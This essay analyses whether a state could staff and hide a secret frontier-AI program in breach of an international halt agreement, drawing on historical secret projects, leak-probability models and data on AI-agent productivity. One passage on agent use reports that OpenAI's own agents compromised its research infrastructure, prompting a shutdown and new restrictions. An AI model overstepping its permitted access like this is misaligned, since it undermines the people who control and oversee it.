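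Harris and Harris spent a year working out how such a project might operate, interviewing more than 100 people, including AI researchers, laboratory executives and former intelligence officers. Interviewees described weak security at the leading laboratories. One researcher mentioned a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies probably saw everything it did. A former OpenAI researcher said managers had left two serious flaws unfixed for months, although together the flaws would have let someone copy the company's most valuable model.

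Harris and Harris blame a culture that prizes speed. Researchers recommend friends for jobs with little thought for security, and news of secret training runs spreads through social circles. Harris and Harris think most laboratories are deeply averse to anything beyond token security measures, though several interviewees said security had improved over the previous year. The report can't show how common these attitudes are, because its sources are mostly anonymous and people who agree to talk to security investigators may be unusually worried about security.

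The controls it recommends would greatly change researchers' daily lives. Investigators would ask where a researcher's relatives live and where she has travelled. Security staff would monitor her communications and could inspect her personal phone and laptop. The site would ideally be far from any city, because spies with laser microphones can hide more easily in a crowded area.

Harris and Harris accept that people used to San Francisco may not want this. But they suspect that many of the best researchers would come anyway, because those researchers see the work as a calling and would hate to be left behind. This guess is based on people Harris and Harris know. It is reasonable for some researchers, but a planner couldn't use it to work out whether 30 or 80 per cent of them would come.

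### Why some would come

The physicists who went to Los Alamos also came from an open profession, and many at first dismissed Szilard's appeals for secrecy. Aschenbrenner points out that they changed their minds as experiments made a bomb look possible. Within a few years, some of the same people were living behind a fence and handing over their letters unsealed. A scientific culture can evidently change quickly if its members are frightened enough.

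Some AI researchers already have a similar fear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the United States (Willison, 2026). Researchers who share this worry might accept a closed site for a few years as national service, especially during a war or after a frightening advance by China. Chinese researchers could feel the same way about the United States.

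AI staff are also more used to secrecy than academic physicists were in 1940, since many already work under publication limits or in compartments like OpenAI's tents. But they accepted these rules in exchange for high pay, and they could go home after work.

Computing power may be a stronger attraction. According to ChinaTechNews, researchers went to China's largest technology companies partly for their huge computing clusters. Researchers who leave lose access to their employer's cluster. A government that owned the largest cluster could let its researchers run experiments that nobody else could.

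An international agreement to halt frontier AI would strengthen this attraction. Today a researcher who dislikes a closed site can do similar work at several companies. If an agreement stopped that work everywhere else, a secret program might be the only place left to do it, and salaries outside would probably fall. A violator may therefore find it easier to recruit than a secret program would today. But people who joined would know, or might later discover, that the program was breaking the agreement.

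High pay could help recruit and keep a small team. Paying 300 researchers $10 million a year each would cost $3 billion. That is less than half of one per cent of what the four largest cloud companies plan to spend on data centres and AI chips in 2026, which 宁明亮 puts at more than $700 billion. Paying them so much more than other government scientists would be politically awkward, but a government could avoid this by leaving them on their companies' payrolls, as it does with defence contractors' employees.

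### Why others would refuse

High pay is a weaker incentive for people who are already rich. If Anthropic goes public, some of its staff may never need another salary. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that Amodei has warned colleagues that more people are joining for the money rather than the mission. Those people would be hard to recruit to an isolated site once they were rich, and employees with unvested shares might not want to leave the company before collecting them.

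A secret job would also make it harder to get the next one. In China, employers base an ordinary researcher's pay on her best-known papers and her experience on important projects, according to 智能涌现. Someone who spent three years in a secret program would have no new papers and might not be allowed to describe the project. The gap would matter less to a famous researcher than to someone just out of a doctorate, who would be giving up the years in which people usually make their names. A state could offer her a guaranteed career in return, as the weapons laboratories do, but she would have to trust that the program would last.

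Families would be a further obstacle, as they were at Los Alamos. A researcher's partner may have a career that can't move to a remote town, and if the partner refuses to go, the researcher probably won't go either. Immigrants might have to limit contact with parents abroad. A closed program would therefore tend to attract people who were young, single and native-born, or whose partners also worked there.

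Some people would object to the work itself. The best-known surveys on this were done in 2019, before ChatGPT, and are now out of date. Zhang and colleagues, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed their peers working on lethal autonomous weapons but were much less opposed to other military work, especially logistics. In a smaller survey of 160 American AI professionals, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) found that most were positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded projects, and more willing to work on them if the purpose was humanitarian.

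Neither survey included a question about willingness to live at a closed site. Both suggest that objections depend heavily on what the work is for. If managers of a compartmentalized program hide its purpose, people who would have supported that purpose have less reason to join, and those who would have objected may feel deceived when they find out.

### Do staff protests predict refusals?

AI employees have become used to objecting in public. Nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI signed the letter "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI use. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it would not allow its technology to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signatories were defending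 particular limits, and many may be willing to do other military work.

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" attracted more people, but it was hardly a protest. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. It had 1,134 signatories in a copy of the list made on the day of publication, akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, and later reached 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI published a supportive statement, which Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, said they didn't want a pause.

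Of the first 1,134 people to sign, 267 did so anonymously, even though their bosses' names were on the list. Some evidently saw a risk in supporting even a mild statement. They might also keep quiet about doubts inside a secret program, so managers there could easily overestimate how content their staff were.

Signing a letter is also much easier than giving up a job. In 2018 nearly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned, as Gizmodo reported at the time. Google did not renew the contract, so most of the objectors got what they wanted without leaving. A government with a secret program would be less likely to give way, so more of its staff might have to choose between staying and resigning.

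"Pacing the Frontier" is most relevant to a program that would break an agreement to slow AI development. Its signatories asked for the means to slow development safely, and a state that cheated on such an agreement would need some of them, or people like them, to undermine it. I expect more of them would refuse that work than would refuse to join an openly acknowledged defence project.

### Persuading people or forbidding them to leave

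A state that lets people resign has to keep its offer attractive every year. This is expensive, but managers learn early from resignations that something is wrong. They can then raise pay, improve housing or relax a pointless rule.

A state that can forbid exit doesn't need to match foreign salaries, but it gets less warning that people are unhappy, because they can't quit. They may instead do only what they have to, and no one can force them to have good ideas. It is also hard for others to tell whether a researcher is trying, because most research ideas fail anyway.

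In practice most states would combine coercion with incentives. China now gives officials wide powers to stop engineers and founders from leaving (Prior, 2026, *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*), and it also offers grants and good jobs. Its AI industry is attractive in its own right. Ambitious researchers now have many chances to work at the forefront of the field in China, compared with few a decade ago, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reports that a growing number of researchers were returning in mid-2026.

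Returning carries risks besides losing the freedom to leave. Alexander Yen, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, recalls the weapons scientists Yao Tongbin and Deng Jiaxian, who went back to China after the 1949 revolution and were persecuted in the Cultural Revolution. The state had welcomed both men. A researcher deciding today whether to go home has to consider how a future government might treat her, as well as the current terms.

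Coercion may look successful for years before its effect on recruitment becomes obvious. A hypothetical program with 1,000 staff normally loses 100 people a year and hires 100. It then forbids most departures, so losses fall to 40 a year, but the ban deters half the potential recruits, so it hires only 50. After five years the program has grown to 1,050 staff, but it has hired only 250 people instead of 500. In a field that changes as fast as AI, having half as many newcomers could matter more than having 50 extra staff.

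There is little direct evidence that exit controls drive young AI researchers abroad early. The Soviet case can't settle the question, because ordinary citizens couldn't leave either. The people who emigrated from Russia's nuclear towns after 1991 were mostly young, but they were escaping unpaid wages as well as old restrictions.

Recent Chinese data point the other way, since more researchers trained in China have been staying there. But this trend mostly predates the controls on private AI staff, and the researchers counted in the NeurIPS study had chosen where to study and work years earlier, so the data don't show that the controls are harmless.

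Young people can leave early only if another country will admit them. A researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), expects elite researchers to keep moving between countries while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. China's exit rules mainly affect the elite, so this prediction fits visa barriers better than exit rules. The United States is making it harder for foreign researchers to come, which may help China keep people who would otherwise leave for fear of Chinese exit controls.

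A useful test would compare Chinese graduates with Indian ones, who also face American visa barriers but not similar exit controls at home. If exit controls are driving people out early, the share of Chinese graduates taking their first AI job abroad should rise relative to the Indian share from 2026 onwards. The comparison would be imperfect because American officials often screen Chinese students more strictly, but it could also include jobs in Singapore, Britain and Canada.

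## Could isolated AI engineers keep up with the field?

A closed program that recruited good researchers would still have to keep them productive while cutting them off from most of their field. AI developers borrow heavily from one another. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 methods used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 methods in its model, and this may overstate its share because developers tend to cite their own work.

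The other twelve came from outside DeepSeek, which could learn them without talking to anyone because their inventors had published them. A small company could therefore come close to the frontier partly by reading. An isolated team could have read the same papers, but it would have more trouble with unpublished knowledge and with tools that run only on someone else's computers.

### What can a team copy in?

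Staff at an air-gapped site can still import material by downloading it on an outside computer, checking it for malicious code and carrying it to the internal network. The table lists what AI researchers use from outside, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody seems to have measured how fast imported copies go out of date, so the times in the table are rough guesses.

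| Outside source | Can a team copy it in? | How quickly does the copy age? | What can't the team copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Yes | Over months | The authors' advice and the failures they left out |
| Open-source software | Yes, after security checks | Over weeks or months, though old versions still run | Help from the people who maintain it |
| Open-weight models | Yes | Over months, as better ones appear | Usually the training data and much of the know-how |
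| Commercial AI assistants | Not usually, because they run on the developer's servers | – | The assistant itself |
| Conferences | Only papers and recorded talks | Over months | Private conversations |
| Know-how of new hires | Only by hiring them | Over a year or so | Anything the field learns after they join |

An isolated team can easily copy outside software, but maintaining it is tedious. Programs for training AI models rely on many open-source packages, which rely on particular versions of one another, so one update may require several more, each with its own security check. The team can avoid much of this work by updating rarely, but then it has to write its own support for new chips and methods. It also can't post a puzzling error on a public forum without revealing something about its system.

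Isolated engineers would probably suffer most from losing commercial AI assistants. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, the company's coding agent. In June 2026, the median researcher there generated more than 50 times as much AI output as in November 2025. The amount of text is a poor measure of research, but the way these researchers work has clearly changed.

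OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount, or 120 people in a team of 300, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The question was hypothetical. An isolated team could also still run open-weight models as agents, so it would lose only the difference between those and the best commercial ones.

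Poor AI coding assistants could also make recruitment harder. In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to follow up an experiment on how AI affects programmers' speed. Developers refused to join because they would not code without AI tools, according to the blog post *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, by VibecodedThis.

A program built around a leading developer would largely avoid these problems because it could run the developer's own model at the isolated site, but it would have to supply the compute. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at list prices. At that rate, agents for 300 researchers would cost $720,000 a day, or $180 million over 250 working days. The developer would pay less than list price to run them, but they would take up chips that could otherwise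 run experiments.

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with many more restrictions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that computing for reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results, fell sharply while teams adapted. Part of the fall came from a deliberate two-week pause in training, so it doesn't show how much the restrictions alone reduced computing.

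A second round of restrictions in August applied to only one model, Astra. The chips assigned to Astra-class models for this training fell by another 59 per cent in a week, but researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, and total use hardly changed. They could do this because the other models were under looser rules, and they could not have done it at a site with the same strict rules for all its work.

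### Reading without asking

An isolated researcher can read a paper but can't ask its authors about it, because the questions would show what the program was working on. Papers mostly describe what worked. Barnett points out that published accounts leave out a potentially large amount of computing used for failed experiments. An author could tell a reader which variants failed and save them weeks of repeating those experiments, but an isolated researcher has to repeat them or guess.

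Researchers tend to share more with people who can offer something in return, and a researcher in a secret program can offer very little. She would therefore lose some of the benefit of a conference even if security officers let her attend and listen.

New hires can bring in some of this know-how, so turnover is less harmful than it looks. A program that keeps all its staff for five years has few vacancies, so hardly anyone arrives with recent experience from outside. The ordinary AI companies described earlier constantly lose researchers to one another, who take their know-how with them.

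Engineers also learn less from reading published research than they used to, because the leading companies now withhold more of their results. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining AI research at Anthropic, with unusually good access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. All outsiders miss that evidence, but an ordinary competitor can try to hire someone who knows it, while a closed program must also persuade that person to work in isolation.

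Barnett cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. By a rough calculation, a team that stopped improving its methods would need three times as much compute as its rivals after one year and nine times as much after two. If its own research and imported papers let it improve at half the outside rate, it would need about 1.7 times as much after one year and three times as much after two. The estimate dates from 2024, and progress has since sped up, so the real gap may be larger.

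A state could use more chips to make up for less efficient methods for a while. But the extra chips would leave more physical evidence, so falling behind could eventually make a secret program easier to find.

### How much compute does a new idea need?

Scher cites an estimate from Barnett's catalogue that about half the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Barnett worked from each method's original paper to estimate how much computing the experiments used in total and how powerful the hardware was. The inventors of the transformer trained their models on a single machine with eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100, so a small group with modest equipment can evidently make a very important discovery.

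Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no computing in total, because many of them performed the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a whole model. But such methods can still require many chips at once. ZeRO, which divides a model's training among chips, used hardware with about the capacity of 50 H100s.

These figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing. They also cover only two families of open models, and companies with closed models may have needed more for their own discoveries. The hardware capacity used for methods in the catalogue also roughly doubled each year. If that continued, a typical new method in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, so the eight-chip figure describes past research better than it describes what a program would need now.

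Many ideas also have to be tested at scale. According to Scher, practitioners report that many methods that do well in small experiments do badly in large ones. Scher also cites research showing that several of the most important innovations benefit small and large training runs differently. A team with eight chips might therefore find many promising ideas without being able to tell which ones to use.

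Isolation makes it harder to learn which ideas work in large training runs. When a company publishes the results of such a run, other researchers can drop the ideas that failed and build on those that worked. If companies stop publishing these results, an isolated team has to run more of the large tests itself.

DeepSeek's published work shows how useful the details can be, and how much hardware a full model still needs. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the company trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the full training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that many chips. A Llama model with similar or worse performance took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers, but better methods seem to have saved it a great deal of compute. It still used 256 times as many chips as the eight in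 Barnett's comparison.

### Can AI agents replace missing colleagues?

AI agents now do a growing share of AI research, so a program may need fewer people than it would have two years ago. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

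Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the improvement since March may partly reflect better choices about what to delegate.

A success rate of 46 per cent saves less than 46 per cent of the labour, because people have to check the results. Suppose researchers give agents 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, or 300 hours in all. The agents complete 46 tasks, and people do the other 54, which takes 162 hours. If checking takes half an hour per task, that adds 50 hours, for a total of 212 hours and a saving of about 29 per cent. If checking took an hour and a half per task, the total would be 312 hours, 12 more than without the agents.

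Agents can also provide some of the help that colleagues used to give. Several OpenAI teams held regular sessions to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. An isolated engineer could likewise ask an agent about a fault instead of writing to an outside expert. The agent can draw on its training data and the program's own code, but not on what a rival company recently learned and kept secret.

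Agents have been weakest at judging which ideas are worth pursuing, which is also where outside conversation probably helps most. OpenAI wrote in a September post that people still set research priorities and decided which results to follow up. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. In November, researchers still complained about the agents' judgment, but they credited Codex with helping to produce key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

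Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude models led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but ran none of the measured work entirely on their own. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind these figures.

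METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. If the main estimate is about right, a program that starts with a leading company's best model has a large advantage over one that starts with whatever it can download, and the gap could widen as each uses its agents to build the next model.

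### An illustrative team of 300

A hypothetical program has 300 researchers and loses a fifth of their output to isolation. The team size is roughly what Aschenbrenner expected for an American project. The one-fifth loss is also an assumption, because nobody has measured the effect of isolation on AI researchers.

The team would then match the output of 240 researchers working in the open. To return to its original output, it would need each person to produce a quarter more, since 240 × 1.25 = 300, which means doing the same work in 80 per cent of the time. In the example above, agents saved 29 per cent of the time on the tasks they attempted, so tasks of that kind would have to make up about two-thirds of the team's working time. This seems plausible for a team with good agents, but it would be much harder for one with weak agents or a lot of unusual work.

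The result depends heavily on the assumed loss. To offset a 30 per cent loss of output, like that of the American biochemists in the First World War, agents would have to raise output per person by 43 per cent. They would have to double it to offset a 50 per cent loss.

Even if agents restored the isolated team's old output, it would still trail rivals that used the same agents. An open team of 300 would also produce a quarter more, as much as 375 people without agents, which would leave the isolated team a fifth behind. To catch up, the program would need better models, more compute per person or more staff. Without agents, it would need 375 people to match the open team's original output, so it would have to recruit and clear another 75.

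If agents instead doubled output per person, 188 isolated researchers could do what 300 did in the open without agents. A smaller team also has fewer people who might leak. But researchers aren't interchangeable. If ten people each understand a different part of the training process, a manager can't cut the team to six just because everyone works faster, unless the agents can also cover the missing specialities.

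### What if the rest of the field stops?

An agreement to halt frontier AI would leave an isolated team with much less new research to keep up with. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The papers and software a program had already copied would go out of date much more slowly.

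Scher's estimates of the present workforce range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and everyone at AI chip companies. Scher's preferred estimate for people relevant to frontier development is tens of thousands. If the number were 20,000, the remaining effort would equal that of 200 to 2,000 people. A secret program with the output of 240 people could then be one of the largest research efforts in the world, even after its losses from isolation.

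The workforce would still be tiny by today's standards, so progress would probably be slow unless agents did most of the research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Scher thinks AI may be doing a substantial share of the work, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A program that already had such a system could run as many copies as its chips allowed. Nobody outside the companies knows how much a shortage of chips would then slow progress.

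## Does isolation keep a program secret?

After a worldwide halt, a secret program could be one of the largest AI research efforts left, but only while it stayed hidden. Past programs with isolated staff kept their secrets from the public for much longer than from rival governments. The table shows roughly how long six secrets lasted, counted from when there was something to hide.

| Secret | Kept from | For about how long |
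|---|---|---|
| The Manhattan Project | The American public | Three years |
| The design of the plutonium bomb | The Soviet government | Less than a year |
| The plutonium town near Tomsk, now Seversk | American intelligence | Eight years at most |
| The 1957 accident at the Chelyabinsk-65 plutonium plant | The Soviet public | Three decades |
| Israel's underground plutonium plant at Dimona | The public everywhere | Two decades |
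| The Third Front as a whole | Foreign scholars | Nearly two decades |

All six secrets in the table eventually became public. Nobody knows how many others have stayed hidden, so the table may make keeping a secret look harder than it is.

### Spies inside the fence

The controls at Los Alamos may have delayed its spies, but they didn't stop them. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. After he moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, his courier lost touch with him for about six months. They met again in February 1945, when Fuchs visited his sister in Massachusetts, and in June they met in Santa Fe, where he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall first approached Soviet agents in October 1944 while on leave in New York, at about the time the laboratory relaxed its travel limits. The first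 Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was largely a copy of the American design.

Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed on secrets of the bomb and went undetected for years. Fuchs confessed only in January 1950, after American codebreakers had found signs of him in Soviet telegrams, and the public did not learn about Hall until the 1990s. A state that broke an AI agreement might likewise keep believing its secret was safe long after another government had found out.

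Hall later said he had feared what might happen if only the United States had nuclear weapons. The draft treaty on superintelligence relies on similar fears.

### Clues that outsiders pieced together

Outsiders can also discover a program without an insider's help. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak found that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves. American scientists published nothing in reply. JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet bomb program's leader, as saying that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

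By 1942 Flerov was a lieutenant in the Soviet forces. He came across recent foreign journals and noticed that they no longer carried articles on nuclear physics, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet program. According to the Nuclear Museum, he wrote a similar letter to the physicist Igor Kurchatov the same year.

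American physicists had been holding back papers since 1940 to protect their results. They succeeded, but a knowledgeable reader who noticed the missing papers could suspect that they were hiding something. Flerov could infer that a bomb program probably existed, but not how the bomb would work. He was also lucky to be right, because wartime physicists had other reasons to stop publishing, such as moving to radar research.

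Besides his letter, Soviet spies had reported on British bomb research in 1941. According to Scientific Russia, the authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western work. In October 1944 the head of Soviet state security assured Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the bomb program, that his agency was still seeking more detail on uranium research abroad (Merkulov (1944), in *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*).

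Isolating the residents of the Soviet closed cities did not hide the buildings, railways and power lines the towns needed. American intelligence had few sources inside the cities, so it relied heavily on what it could see from outside. A U-2 spy plane photographed the plutonium town near Tomsk in August 1957. The next year an American electricity expert used a Soviet magazine's picture of a control room to help work out how much power the nuclear plants in the Urals received.

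The same isolation was much better at keeping secrets from ordinary people. In September 1957 a waste tank exploded at the Chelyabinsk-65 plant and contaminated a large area. The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev mentioned the accident in a British magazine in 1976, and a senior British nuclear official dismissed the story as rubbish. Medvedev then searched Soviet scientific journals and found ecology papers on fish and plants in heavily contaminated lakes that didn't explain where the radioactivity had come from. He used them to reconstruct the accident. Soviet officials admitted it in 1989. The CIA had received reports of it many years earlier but had not made them public.

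At Dimona, an insider revealed an underground plant that visiting inspectors had missed, where Israel separated plutonium for weapons. The United States had publicly identified the Israeli site as a reactor in December 1960, and American scientists visited it several times during the 1960s without finding the plant. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, worked there for about nine years and secretly took photographs. After losing his job and leaving Israel, he gave them to the *Sunday Times*, which published his story in October 1986. Experts who studied it concluded that Israel had far more nuclear weapons than outsiders had thought.

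Israeli agents had already lured Vanunu from London to Rome and abducted him. He spent 18 years in prison, and Israel then barred him from leaving the country. If it had done so when he lost his job, he would have found it much harder to reach the newspaper.

The Third Front was a different sort of secret. Naughton thinks nearly everyone in China knew the general story, though newspapers described individual projects without mentioning that they belonged to one program. In 1982, soon after an absolute ban on using the program's name had ended, Naughton was in China but could not get permission for the survey of state firms he had planned, so he read economics articles in a university library instead. He copied each mention of the Third Front, and each admission that a particular firm was part of it, onto an index card. He left with more than a hundred cards, enough for his 1988 article, the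 first serious study of the whole program.

This method worked only because the censors had relaxed. By then the program was nearly over, so the method was useful for writing history but would have worked much too late to enforce an agreement.

### How many people can keep a secret?

A simple formula shows why the number of insiders matters. Let p be the chance that one insider discloses the program in a given year, N the number of insiders and T the number of years. One insider stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p, so all of them stay silent throughout with probability (1 − p)^(NT). The chance that at least one discloses it is therefore:

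P = 1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

Suppose each insider has a 1 in 2,000 chance of disclosing the program each year. Over three years, the chance of at least one disclosure is about 26 per cent with 200 insiders and over 99 per cent with 5,000.

That rate is an assumption, but the record at Los Alamos suggests it is not absurd. If 2,000 people there had useful access for two years, Fuchs and Hall were two disclosures in 4,000 person-years, which is exactly 0.0005 per person-year. Investigators and historians have identified at least two more spies at the laboratory, and counting them would double the rate. But the Soviet Union was then an ally and many young scientists sympathised with communism, so a program today might employ fewer people willing to help its main rival.

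Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated lower rates from three American scandals that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of having come out by the time it did, and calculated p from that. For PRISM, 30,000 insiders and six years gave about four disclosures per million insiders a year. For the FBI, 500 insiders and six years gave a rate 60 times as high.

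The table applies these rates to a three-year program, using the simple formula.

| Yearly chance that one insider discloses | 200 insiders | 5,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 (illustrative) | 26% | Over 99% |
| 0.000245 (Grimes's highest estimate) | 14% | 97% |
| 0.00000409 (Grimes's lowest estimate) | 0.2% | 6% |

Grimes's own formula caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, so it gives lower figures for large groups. For 5,000 insiders at his highest rate, it gives 88 per cent instead of 97.

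The result evidently depends more on the choice of p than on the arithmetic, and these estimates of p are poor. Grimes deliberately chose figures that would make secrets look easy to keep. For PRISM, he counted the agency's entire staff of 30,000, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. If only 1,000 people knew about it, the estimate of p would be thirty times as high.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes the same objection to counting whole institutions, but points out a bias in the other direction. All three secrets came out, and a sample that includes no secrets that were kept tends to overstate how often people talk. Nobody knows which error is larger.

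Hagen also objects that leaks often fail to expose anything. Before Edward Snowden, a telephone company technician and two National Security Agency employees raised the alarm about the agency's surveillance, with little effect. Snowden succeeded because he had documents. A group that included a Public Health Service employee sent an editorial about the Tuskegee study to two leading newspapers, and nothing happened.

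This is a strong objection to using the formula to predict public scandals. It applies less to verification, because an intelligence service that already suspects a violation will follow up a tip that a busy editor might ignore. But the service would also receive false tips, so it would still want a document, a photograph or a location it could check.

### People who leak together, and people who leave

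The formula treats insiders as if each decided alone whether to talk. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper on Grimes's model, calls the process ["memoryless"], meaning that what has happened in the program so far has no effect on the chance of a leak next year. But insiders share experiences and discuss them. If managers stop paying wages, or staff discover that their work breaks an agreement, many people at once may become more willing to talk, while a colleague's arrest may frighten all of them into silence.

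This makes a leak less certain than the formula predicts. If a program is equally likely to have a loyal staff, with p = 0.0001, or a discontented one, with p = 0.0009, the average is still 0.0005. With 5,000 insiders over three years, a discontented staff is almost sure to produce a leak, but a loyal one has only a 78 per cent chance of doing so. The overall chance of a leak is 89 per cent, so the program has about a one in nine chance of staying secret, compared with one in 1,800 under the formula. A verifier who hears nothing from a large workforce therefore can't be as confident as the formula implies.

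Turnover makes disclosure more likely, because people who leave still know the secret. A team of 200 that replaces 40 people a year has 120 former insiders after three years. If current staff and former insiders each have a 0.05 per cent chance of disclosing the secret in any year (p = 0.0005), the chance of a disclosure within three years is 32 per cent, compared with 26 per cent without turnover. After ten years there are 400 former insiders, and the chance is 86 per cent instead of 63. A team of the same size that lost people as fast as Hanford's construction force would have 1,440 former insiders after three years.

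Grimes's first formula mishandled changes in the number of insiders. It implied that the chance of a secret having already come out could fall as insiders died, but that chance can only rise or stay the same over time. Grimes (2016) fixed this five weeks later in *Correction*, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the corrected formula.

Former insiders may be more likely to talk than current staff, since they have less to lose and some left with a grievance. Vanunu fits this pattern. But their knowledge goes out of date, and someone who left two years ago can't say whether the program is still running.

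### What could outsiders notice?

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with restrictions on AI research and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects. Some of that intelligence would come from public sources. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects scientific literature to look for undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks inspectors could monitor AI research the same way.

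They would find a silence harder to interpret than Flerov did. If an agreement banned frontier research, thousands of people would stop publishing on it to obey the law, and many AI companies had already stopped publishing their best results for commercial reasons. It would be more useful to find out where those people had gone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that inspectors monitor the employment of researchers who used to do restricted work or now work in neighbouring fields. It estimates that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, probably only hundreds of them critical to frontier development, so tracking a large share of them may be practical.

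A disappearance would still be weak evidence about any one person. Suppose 300 of 20,000 relevant researchers work in a secret program, and inspectors flag anyone who has dropped out of public professional life. They flag 180 of the 300, but also the 5 per cent of other researchers who have retired, fallen ill or changed careers. That adds 985 people, so fewer than one in six of those flagged work in the program.

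Disappearances are more informative when they occur in groups, because a new program may recruit several close colleagues within a few months, whereas people who retire or fall ill are scattered across many employers. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to detect hiring and rentals of AI chips, which could show whether the disappearances coincided with unusual spending. Police could also pose as recruiters for a covert project to find researchers willing to join one.

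China's travel rules make some of these signs less useful. If most leading researchers need approval to go abroad, a specialist's absence from a foreign conference is weak evidence of what she is working on. Inspectors would have to rely more on whether she still teaches, supervises students or appears at events in China.

### What could inspectors ask?

Interviews would let inspectors look for violations without waiting for someone to report them. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. The draft AI agreement would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers with relevant experience.

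Inspectors might need to conduct many interviews. If 200 of 20,000 researchers were in a secret program, 1,000 randomly chosen interviewees would include about ten of them. If each of those ten had a one in ten chance of giving something away, the chance that at least one would do so is about two in three. Both the one in ten chance and the random selection are assumptions. Inspectors could improve the odds by concentrating on people with the rarest skills.

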